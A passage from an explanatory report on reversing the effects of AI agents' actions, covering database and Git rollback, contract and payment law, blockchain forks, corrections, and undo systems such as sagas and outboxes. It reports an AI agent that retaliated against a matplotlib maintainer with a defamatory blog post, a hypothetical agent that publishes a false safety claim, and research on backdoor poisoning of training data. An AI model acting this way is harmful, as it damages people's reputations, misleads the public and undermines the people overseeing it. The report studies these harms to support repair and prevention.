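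Deleting the table didn't always restore the database to its earlier state, even when nobody else had used the table. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, which remained after the deletion. This leftover table was empty and would rarely matter.

Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value before the agent updated an existing row. Their undo command restored that value only if the row still held the agent's value. It restored the right row even when someone had since changed a different one. If someone had changed the same row, the command found no match and left the newer value in place.

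These were small tests on local files, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often. The edits happened one at a time, so the tests don't cover a colleague saving a change during the repair.

### How Git keeps its past

Most programmers use Git to record changes to source code. Each commit stores a snapshot of the project and a reference to the commit before it. A branch is a label that points to the latest commit in a line of development. When developers clone a repository, they normally copy its whole history, so old versions of shared code often exist on many computers that an agent can't reach.

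Git protects only what somebody has committed. If an agent overwrites a file that contains uncommitted work, Git may have no copy to restore.

Programmers can take back a commit in several ways:

- A **revert** adds a new commit that makes the opposite change. The unwanted commit stays in the history.
- A **reset** moves the branch label back to an earlier commit. A soft reset leaves the files as they are, while a hard reset also overwrites them and can destroy uncommitted work.
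- **Rewriting history** replaces existing commits with new ones that leave out the unwanted change. A forced upload, or force push, then replaces the shared branch.

A revert is usually safest on a shared branch, because it doesn't remove anybody else's commits. It uses a three-way merge, so it has the same limit as in the file tests. If later commits changed the same lines, Git stops and a person has to resolve the conflict. After a history rewrite, other developers still have the old commits in their clones and may accidentally push the unwanted change again.

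Waghmare and Sufi tested the soft reset, which their list of tools gave as the way to undo a commit. It restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit but failed in two other situations.

In one case, the agent had committed while a merge was in progress. During a merge, Git keeps small files that record which branch it is merging in. Resetting the repository restored the code but not these files. If a programmer then committed again, Git would record an ordinary commit, with no sign that the two branches had been merged.

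In the other case, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The undo command moves the branch back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, but the branch no longer included it. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this error. When it wasn't, the software did not reset the branch and left the matter to a person.

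### What a reverted commit leaves behind

A revert changes the code in a repository, but by then the unwanted commit may have had effects elsewhere.

Reverting code in a repository doesn't change programs that are already running. A company has to build and deploy the reverted version before its customers stop getting the faulty one. Data that the faulty code produced, such as the prices on past orders, also stays wrong until somebody corrects it.

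Reverting an agent's commit can break code that other programmers have since built on it. Suppose an agent adds a function and a colleague then writes code in a different file that calls it. Git removes the function without reporting a conflict, because the colleague's code is in a different file, and the program then fails. Git compares lines of text and doesn't check whether the combined program works, so developers need to run their tests after a revert.

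Reverting a merge in Git removes the changes that came from the other branch, but the history still records that the branches were merged. If a developer fixes the fault on that branch and merges it again, Git brings in only the new commits and omits the original changes. To restore those changes, the developer has to revert the revert before merging again.

Copies are a bigger problem when the commit contained a secret, such as an access key to a cloud service. If an agent commits a key, a revert deletes it from the current version, but anyone who can read the history can still find it. Rewriting the history removes the key from the shared branch, but it may remain in clones, in forks (separate copies of the repository that other people control) and in the hosting site's caches. Deleting those copies doesn't make the key safe again, because someone may already have written it down. The owner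 has to have the issuing service revoke the key, and then check what anyone did with it before it was revoked.

The PocketOS incident shows how much harm an old, forgotten token can do. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on disk.

A commit can spread further through a published package, which is a bundle of code that other developers download and use in their own programs. The publisher can withdraw a faulty version and release a corrected one, but programs that already contain the faulty version keep using it until their owners update them.

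### Repairing the customer records and the rounding rule

On day ten, the manufacturer's staff could restore the entire customer database to 2:59 p.m. on day seven. That would recover all 3,000 records but also erase three days of orders, new customers and corrections.

It's better to restore the old version onto a separate server and copy back only what the agent changed. Suppose the agent overwrote each customer's category, and staff have since edited 240 of the 3,000 records. In 200 of these they changed something else, such as a phone number, and in the other 40 they corrected the category. For a customer whose category the agent changed from "retail" to "wholesale", the repair command would be:

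`UPDATE customers SET category = 'retail' WHERE id = 1042 AND category = 'wholesale'`

The last condition limits the repair to records that still contain the agent's value. The commands would restore 2,960 categories, keep the 200 unrelated edits and leave the 40 corrected categories unchanged for staff to review by hand. If an employee checked a record and decided that the agent's value was right, the commands would still replace it, so staff should also look for such decisions in the database's log.

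To write these commands, staff need both the old value and the value the agent wrote. They can get the old value from the restored copy and the agent's value from the transaction log or the agent's own records. This is another reason to save those records before restoring the agent to an earlier version.

The billing software has run three times since the agent changed the records, so staff also have to reload the repaired records into it and find any bills based on the incorrect records.

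The rounding rule is easier to reverse in the repository. A programmer can revert the day-four commit in a few minutes if nobody has changed the same lines. But if a colleague wrote a discount function on day six that relies on the new rule, the revert would go through without a conflict and the discounts would be wrong. The programmer should test the rounding and discount code together before deploying.

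Staff can then use the company's deployment log to identify the period to investigate. It begins when the agent's version went live, which may have been some time after the merge, and ends when the corrected version replaced it. Staff can recalculate the price of every sale in that period from the stored order details. Correcting the database entries is simple, but some customers will already have paid the wrong amount.

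## Contracts, payments and published content

The manufacturer still owes refunds to customers who overpaid, even after its staff have corrected the prices in its database. The supply contract and the false safety claim are harder to repair because restoring a backup does not undo them. These effects last because other people have relied on them or learned from them, so repair depends on what those people have done since and on what the company can legally take back.

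### Why an agent's contract binds its user

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to a contract. This doesn't make its contracts void, because lawmakers generally treat the agent as a tool and its signature as the signature of whoever was using it.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the uniform text, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The Act's official comments explain that the required intention comes from people's decision to program and use the machine. In their example, a computer sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock reaches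 a certain level, and the order counts as the owner's act, just as if an employee had typed it.

The drafters had in mind software that follows preset rules. They also expected that later systems might learn and act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. A company that argued a language model is too unpredictable to count as its tool would have to explain why it gave the model authority to sign.

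The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 has three rules for deciding whose action it is when an automated system acts:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it.
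2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result is not enough, on its own, to escape these rules.

UNCITRAL suggests identifying the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, among other things. The user doesn't need to have known about each step. The manufacturer installed the purchasing agent, gave it the file and would have received the goods, so the contract is the manufacturer's.

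This puts the risk of an agent's mistakes on its user, who may have bought the system from another company and have little control over how it works. UNCITRAL still allows such users to bring a claim against the provider. The alternative would put the risk on suppliers, who know even less about the agent and had no say in its instructions. It would also let a company blame its agent for any deal it later regretted.

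### Ways out of a contract

A party bound by a contract may still be able to get out of it. The table lists the main ways to do so and whether each would help the manufacturer.

| Route | What it requires | Would it help the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The other party knew, or in some legal systems should have known, about a basic mistake | No, the supplier saw an ordinary order |
| No chance to correct an error | A person made the error while dealing with the other side's software | No, its own agent made the error |
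| Unexpected action | The user couldn't reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this | Probably not, the agent followed the file it received |
| EU right of withdrawal | A consumer bought at a distance and withdraws in time | No, a company isn't a consumer |
| The contract's own cancellation clause | Payment of the fee | Yes, for $15,000 |

The English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) shows how the first route works. The sellers offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. There were about three skins to the pound, so the buyer must have realised something was wrong, and the judge refused to enforce the sale. Lawyers call this a unilateral mistake, because only one party made it.

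The second route comes from the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, which also follows the uniform US text. Suppose somebody types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a company's sales agent, and the agent offers no chance to correct the number. The buyer can escape the contract if they report the error promptly, return whatever arrived and have not benefited from it. They cannot use this route if the agent provided a confirmation screen. The rule protects only individuals. If a company's own software makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies, according to the official comments, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and one of them failed to use it.

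The requirement not to have benefited can be impossible to meet. A buyer who returns a confidential report has still had access to its contents, which is a benefit under the comments. The comments also rule out this route if the goods have changed in value so much that returning them wouldn't make the seller whole.

The third route is Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which countries can leave out when they enact the rest. It would help the buyer if the purchasing agent had ordered a thousand times the usual quantity for no reason its overseers could have foreseen, and the supplier had noticed that the order was strange. UNCITRAL included the article mainly for systems whose output is hard to predict. The parties can also agree on a different rule, and a supplier with more bargaining power may insist on one.

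Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose shopping agent bought the wrong thing doesn't have to prove a mistake. Since June 19, 2026, online traders have had to provide a button for this, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* requires the label "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The button must stay available throughout the withdrawal period, and the trader must acknowledge the withdrawal with its date and time. Consumers can still withdraw by email or with a form, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

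The right to cancel doesn't cover everything an agent might buy. Mondaq lists made-to-order goods, perishable goods and certain hotel bookings among the exclusions. Financial services whose price moves with the market, such as foreign exchange and shares, are also excluded, because a buyer could otherwise wait two weeks and cancel only the purchases that had lost money.

### Quoine v B2C2

A party that reverses a trade may be breaking a contract, even when the trade obviously resulted from an error. This happened to Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore.

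Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning that it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other customers could trade. A program called Quoter fetched prices from other exchanges and placed Quoine's orders. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out how the trades came about:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the matching changes to Quoter. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
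2. Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran down until there were very few left.
3. The exchange used these orders to value the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. Its software calculated that they might not be able to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
4. Another trader, B2C2, used software that normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few, the software fell back on a price written into its code: 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
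5. On April 19, the exchange matched B2C2's offers with the two customers' purchases in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market price.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. No one on either side had decided to make the trades. Quoine discovered the trades the next day, cancelled them and moved the coins back, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". The company pointed to a risk statement on its website, which warned that Quoine might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges found that Quoine hadn't given customers enough notice to make this warning part of the contract. They also refused to add an unwritten right to reverse trades, because it would have contradicted the written term.

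Quoine's main argument was that the two customers had made a mistake, which raised the question of what B2C2 knew. B2C2's software always produced the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. Because they considered his knowledge up to the moment of the trade, a programmer who learned of the mistake before then and let the software run to profit from it would have been at fault.

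The programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running when it had no data, and had lowered it twice. The trial judge called this opportunistic but "in no respect sinister". A majority of four of the five judges agreed that Boonen neither knew nor should have known about the customers' mistake. In any case, they held, the mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. They therefore decided that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. They rejected a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

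Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have allowed the reversal. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance argued that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He thought the law should allow a reversal in such a case if it causes no detriment and no outsider has acquired an interest. The majority replied that traders who choose to deal through algorithms give up the chance to look at each contract before it takes effect. The majority's rule gives traders more certainty but would prevent fewer windfalls than Mance's.

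By the time of the trial, nobody could restore the original position exactly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The price of bitcoin had also risen so much that handing over the coins would have caused Quoine substantial hardship, so the trial judge refused to order it to do so. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

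The majority's test is harder to apply to a language model because nobody chooses in advance the prices it will offer, whereas Boonen had typed the price of 10 bitcoin into his code. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for systems that act without human involvement. A court might look instead at what the company knew when it wrote the agent's instructions, and at what its staff learned from the logs while the agent was running.

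Exchanges can avoid Quoine's problem by adopting, before anything goes wrong, rules that let them reverse trades. UNCITRAL's Article 8 expressly preserves such rules. Stock exchanges have them too, but their rules usually cover only extreme prices. After the Knight Capital accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in just six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%.

### Card disputes and final payments

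Suppose the purchasing agent had also paid the supplier a $12,000 deposit. Whether the company could get it back would depend partly on how the agent had paid.

If the payment had been by card, the company could dispute the charge. The cardholder's bank takes the money back through the card network, and the merchant can then contest the reversal with evidence. Card networks allow up to 120 days for many kinds of dispute. Consumers in the US also have a legal right to dispute a billing error on a credit card within 60 days of the first statement that shows it.

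Card disputes are meant for problems such as fraud, duplicate charges and goods that never arrive. They don't cover purchases the buyer regrets. A company that gave its agent a card would struggle to call the charge unauthorised, and the supplier could produce the signed contract. Even if the company won the dispute, the supplier could still sue for the deposit. A duplicate payment, like the one Zheng and colleagues produced by restoring an agent in a simulation, would give the company a much stronger case.

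If the agent had paid through Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, the payment would be final once the Federal Reserve had credited the receiving bank. That bank could then pass the money on at once. If the Federal Reserve could reverse the payment a week later, the receiving bank might have to recall payments of its own, and so might the banks it had paid. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same cascade among computers that roll back after exchanging messages. Finality prevents this cascade, but it also leaves mistaken payments in place.

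A court can still order the recipient to send the money back in a new payment. In August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, when it meant to send about $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a judge ruled that they were entitled to it. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

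### Two thefts on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers keep. It has no central operator who can reverse a payment in ether, its currency. The people who run the computers can change the record only if enough of them adopt new software. They did this after a theft in 2016 but refused to after a much larger one in 2025.

The first theft was from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. The program paid out money before it updated the investor's balance. On June 17, 2016, an attacker used this flaw to repeat a withdrawal before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. However, the program's rules locked the stolen ether in a separate fund for about a month.

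This gave Ethereum's developers time to debate and write a fix. On July 20, most of the network adopted a hard fork, a rule change incompatible with older software. It moved the fund's ether to a new contract where investors could withdraw their money. Everyone else's transactions since June remained valid because the fork did not rewind the whole record. Some people objected to any interference and kept running the old software. Their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the fork did not take the coins back from the attacker there.

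The second theft was from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. On February 21, 2025, hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The hackers had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of a wallet. Several prominent people in the industry suggested reversing the theft, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea.

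| | The DAO, 2016 | Bybit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen ether | 3.6 million | 400,000 |
| Share of all ether | About 4% | About 0.3% |
| Value at the time | About $50 million | About $1.5 billion |
| Where the ether went | Into one fund, locked for weeks | To many addresses, within hours |
| What went wrong | A faulty program on the blockchain | Staff signed a disguised transaction |
| Outcome | A fork returned the ether to investors | No reversal, and Bybit covered the loss |

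The developers could not repeat the 2016 fix because the hackers had already begun to move the ether and exchange it for other currencies. The only other option was to restore the entire record to its state before the theft. Ethereum was processing over a million transactions a day by then, and a rollback would have cancelled all the legitimate transactions made since.

A rollback would also have made other records inconsistent with Ethereum's. Someone who had sold ether for dollars an hour after the theft would have got the ether back and kept the dollars, because Ethereum's developers have no control over bank accounts. People had also moved money between Ethereum and other blockchains and used ether as security for loans. Tim Beiko, who helped coordinate Ethereum's development, gave these connections as a main reason a rollback was no longer practical.

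Technical obstacles were only part of the reason for the refusal. In 2017, a fault in another program froze about 514,000 ether that nobody had stolen or moved. Releasing it would have been much simpler than reversing the Bybit theft, but the community rejected proposals to do so. Many people had come to believe that Ethereum should not make exceptions, even to help the victims of an obvious error.

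Bybit compensated its customers without a reversal. Within about three days, the exchange had replaced the missing ether through loans, deposits and purchases, which moved the loss from the customers to Bybit.

### Deleting a page and correcting its readers

Staff can delete the purchasing agent's false safety claim from the company's website in a minute, but copies may remain in web archives, search results and screenshots. People who have already read the claim won't learn from the deletion that it was false, and some may keep using the product unsafely because they believe it.

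To reduce the number of people who still believe the claim, the company has to reach them and convince them. If N readers believed it, a correction reaches a share r of them, and a share s of those change their minds, then the number who still believe it is:

N × (1 − r × s)

Suppose 4,000 readers believed the claim, and a correction reaches 25% of them and is accepted by 80% of those it reaches. That leaves 4,000 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 3,200 who still believe it. If everyone the correction reached accepted it, 3,000 would still believe the claim. Doubling its reach to 50%, with acceptance still at 80%, would leave 2,400. The company could email everyone who bought the product, but it probably has no list of the people who only read the page.

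People who have read and understood a correction can still use the original information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still referred to the paint and gas when they explained details such as the thick smoke.

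Estimates of how much influence remains after a correction differ widely. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining influence, with a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a much larger one, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The two analyses selected different studies and calculated the effect differently, so neither figure is a reliable forecast for a product page. Both found that corrections reduce the influence but don't completely remove it.

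Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, and worse when they came late or when people had already seen the claim several times. This suggests that the manufacturer should issue the correction itself, as soon as it can.

An agent can also change people's minds in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK. Among some of the participants, who were contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. In a study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later.

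These experiments measured how much conversations designed to persuade changed people's views on political issues and conspiracy theories. They show that an AI system's influence can last at least a month or two after the conversation. Nobody followed the participants for years, and a short claim on a product page may have a weaker effect than a conversation. Any estimate of how many of the manufacturer's readers will still believe the safety claim next year would therefore be a guess.

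### An agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun had submitted code for a small speed improvement. When Shambaugh turned it down, the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

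Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new contribution. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing and testing it than it would have taken him to write the code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

The agent's blog post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually when people had followed a link straight to its blog rather than reading his account or the full discussion. The estimate is a rough impression, and commenters may not be typical of readers. It also doesn't show how many people changed their minds after seeing his side.

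The technology site Ars Technica soon covered the story and quoted several sentences that Shambaugh had never written. His website blocks AI tools, and he guessed that a journalist had used one that made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and removed the article, but an archived copy remained online.

At first, nobody knew who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, which stores an agent's personality in a text file that both its owner and the agent can edit. Shambaugh considered whether a person had told the agent to retaliate or the behaviour had developed from the file's instructions. In either case, editing the file might have prevented another attack, but it could not undo this one.

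The operator later came forward and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, to keep the agent's account online as a public record. The agent is no longer active on GitHub.

Shambaugh's request shows a disadvantage of deleting harmful content. Once an attack has spread, its target may need the original to show what happened and answer people who have seen only part of it. Leaving the original up with a correction attached can preserve that evidence and warn new readers. Staff still have to take down the manufacturer's safety claim first, but they should keep a private copy.

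### When an agent's output becomes training data

Published content can also influence AI models, including the ones that overseers install as a correction. Developers train language models on large collections of web pages, some of them gathered by crawlers, which are programs that regularly copy the web. Organisations such as Common Crawl keep these copies for years. If a crawler copies a page before its owner deletes it, the text can still end up in a later model's training data.

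Overseers who retrain the purchasing agent on a few examples of their own can control what those examples contain. If they replace its model with a newer one, they depend on the data that the new model's developer collected. The new policy π′ starts from the current state of the world, W_t, and its training data may also come from W_t and may include text that earlier agents wrote.

Agents' writing is already mixed with people's. Another OpenClaw agent wrote one of the comments below Shambaugh's post, and its owner posted it. The AI Incident Database lists several articles and posts about the attack, so a future model may learn about it from them even if the original disappears. An agent that searches the web can find these pages today without retraining.

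Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that adding 250 specially written documents to a model's training data was enough to make it produce nonsense whenever it saw a particular phrase. This held for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers wrote the documents for this purpose, so the result doesn't mean that 250 ordinary blog posts would have a similar effect.

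Text about AI systems can also influence how models trained on it behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems that behaved well or badly. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later safety training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

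Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when models train mostly on the output of other models, quality falls with each generation, with rare facts and phrases disappearing first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human data and adding the new text to it can prevent this. That approach is closer to what developers do.

These experiments make it plausible that what agents publish today will change how later models behave. Nobody has traced a change in a commercial model to one agent's posts, and there is no evidence that the attack on Shambaugh has made any model more hostile to maintainers. Developers also filter their training data and rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to check what they removed.

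The manufacturer cannot easily identify every crawler that copied its product page while the safety claim was online. It can replace the claim with a dated correction at the same address, so later crawls will at least collect the correction.

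## Undo tools for agents and who should carry out the repair

So far, the manufacturer's staff have planned each repair after finding the damage. Developers can also prepare for repairs before an agent acts, by saving what the agent might change, delaying its actions, or recording how to offset them. These methods all predate language models, and several recent systems adapt them for agents.

### Snapshots before risky actions

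A snapshot is a checkpoint of external state that the harness takes just before a risky action:

1. The harness pauses the tool call and works out what it could change.
2. It copies those files or records, and then runs the call.
3. If the result is wrong, it writes the copy back.

The method fails if the first step misses something. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five agent failures, rolled back the files in several ways, and checked whether the work could then continue. They compared ordinary Git commands with their own system, Cordon, which keeps an agent's changes in a separate copy of the files until Cordon approves them.

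| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands put back only the files that Git tracks, so new files from the failed step stayed in place. The clean command deletes such files, but it can also delete a user's own new files. Even with clean, Git didn't restore file permissions that the agent had changed. Cordon has gaps too, because its snapshots save time by skipping some folders that change often, including the one where JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages.

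The checkpoints in current products also miss some changes, such as those that Claude Code makes through shell commands. A partial restore can be worse than none. Suppose a coding agent renames a database column with a shell command, then edits the program to match. Rewinding restores the old program but not the old column name, so the program's queries to that column fail.

### Staging an effect until someone confirms it

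Staging means holding an effect as a draft until the whole task is ready. If the task fails, the harness discards the draft and there is nothing to repair.

Some outside services can keep an action provisional until the agent confirms or cancels it, through a procedure called try-confirm-cancel. In the "try" step, the agent asks a hotel to hold a room and an airline to hold a seat. If both agree, the agent confirms both. If either refuses, the agent cancels the other hold. A hold that nobody confirms usually expires. This only works with services that offer holds, and even a temporary hold affects other customers, because they can't book the room in the meantime.

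For other services, the harness can keep the draft in an outbox, a list of actions waiting for release. When the agent asks to send an email, the harness replies that the email is queued. This works for a confirmation message but not for a request for a price, because the agent needs the price to continue.

An outbox also can't release two irreversible actions as a unit. If it sends a payment and the email that should follow fails, the payment has still gone out. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that software on the agent's side can't solve this, because the services would have to coordinate their commits.

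### Sagas and compensating actions

A saga lets each step take effect at once and prepares a compensating action for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed the method for long database transactions, which held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. They split a long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, that other users' work can run between. Each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

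T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the purchasing agent has to buy parts, have them delivered and get them assembled.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order parts for $12,000 | Cancel the order | $600 |
| 2 | Book a truck for $900 | Cancel the booking | $100 |
| 3 | Reserve a slot at an assembly plant | Release the slot | $0 |

The first two steps succeed, but the plant has no free slots. The harness undoes the steps in reverse, cancelling the truck and then the order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the order first, the truck could still be on its way with nothing to collect. The company has paid $12,900 and gets $12,200 back, so its residual loss is $700.

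A saga guarantees a clean result only if every compensating action works. Suppose the supplier has already cut the metal and refuses to cancel. By then the harness has cancelled the truck, so the company owns $12,000 worth of parts and has no way to collect them. A person has to decide whether to book another truck, find another plant or sell the parts.

The company could have avoided most of this risk by having the agent reserve the assembly slot first. A reservation costs nothing to undo, and if the plant is full, the agent stops before it has bought anything. If the plant is full for one purchase in ten, reserving last costs the company an average of 0.1 × $700 = $70 per purchase.

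### Keeping the undo logic outside the model

Few agent systems include any of these methods. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any rollback. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, so the large gap between these numbers matters more than the exact share.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), an early attempt, gives much of the work to language models, which plan a task and pair each operation with a compensating one. The system stores every operation's inputs, outputs and reasoning outside the agents, so another component can compensate for an operation even if the original agent is no longer available.

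Chang and Geng's experiments mostly show why such records are useful. In one, Claude 3.7 had to replan a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. It scheduled the host to leave the house while the turkey was in the oven, although its instructions required somebody to stay home. SagaLLM stores such rules separately and has small agents check each new plan against them. But the dinner problem tests whether a plan is consistent and doesn't require an agent to cancel anything real.

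*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery outside the agent's reasoning. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. It then informs the agent of what happened. The tool's developer can specify which action cancels which, or RAC can use a language model to work it out.

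In one test, the agent had to schedule jobs on machines that had permanently broken down, so the right response was to give up and leave no partial work in place. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in all three runs, SagaLLM in two, and an ordinary agent with written recovery instructions in none. In an extra run without its usual limits, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. Perera and colleagues had to modify the published SagaLLM code to get it to run, so the original might have done better.

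If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool by default as having no side effects. This is worrying because an email tool usually has no "unsend" function, so RAC could finish a rollback without dealing with an email the agent had sent.

*AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) treats this case more carefully. The system is for serverless functions, short programs that a cloud company runs on request, but the method would suit agents' tool calls too. AtomicFaaS records each outgoing call before forwarding it. It delays an irreversible call, such as a confirmation email, if the program doesn't need the reply. If the program fails, separate software runs the compensating calls from a shared catalogue and tells a person about anything it can't undo.

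They compared AtomicFaaS with a handwritten saga inside a trip-booking program, and made one service at a time fail. The saga reversed the bookings but couldn't recall an email it had already sent. When they shut down the whole program in the middle of a call, the saga compensated nothing, because its recovery code had stopped too. AtomicFaaS left no compensable effects behind in any test. It added about a millisecond to each call, but under heavy load it handled 300 requests a second, compared with 500 for the unprotected version.

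The same reasoning applies to an agent. If the only recovery plan is in the agent's context, a crash or shutdown removes the plan along with the agent.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

Compensation cannot unsend a message. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, therefore delays actions it cannot reverse. It lets a hotel booking go ahead at once because it can cancel the booking later, but it holds an email until the task is complete and all earlier work on the same records has finished.

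Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout. Each method had 500 chances to send an email it was supposed to hold back.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
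| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. The wrongly labelled version shows how much the result depends on classification, which people and models often disagree about. Try-confirm-cancel did equally well here, but developers had to write more code for each tool.

Holding back emails doesn't make an agent better at recovering from other faults. When each tool call in a set of customer-service tasks had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, the checkpoint method finished 16, and the other methods finished two at most.

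Cordon also uses an outbox, but it checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises it, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, and the possible leak is visible only when the steps are considered together. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with risks of this sort. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm occurred, while simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. The researchers designed both the workflows and the comparison, so the result probably overstates how well Cordon would do in ordinary use. Cordon also can't protect against tools whose effects it can't observe.

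### What other people see and do in the meantime

A compensating action comes after the effect, and other people can react in between. When Atomix books a hotel room and cancels it an hour later, the hotel may already have turned another guest away. Heisterberg and colleagues add that compensation produces an equivalent state, not the original one. A refunded customer may still have paid an overdraft fee.

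Agents that work at the same time cause a harder problem. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units in stock:

1. Agent A orders 50 more from a supplier and raises the recorded stock to 150.
2. Agent B sees 150 and sells 120, which leaves 30.
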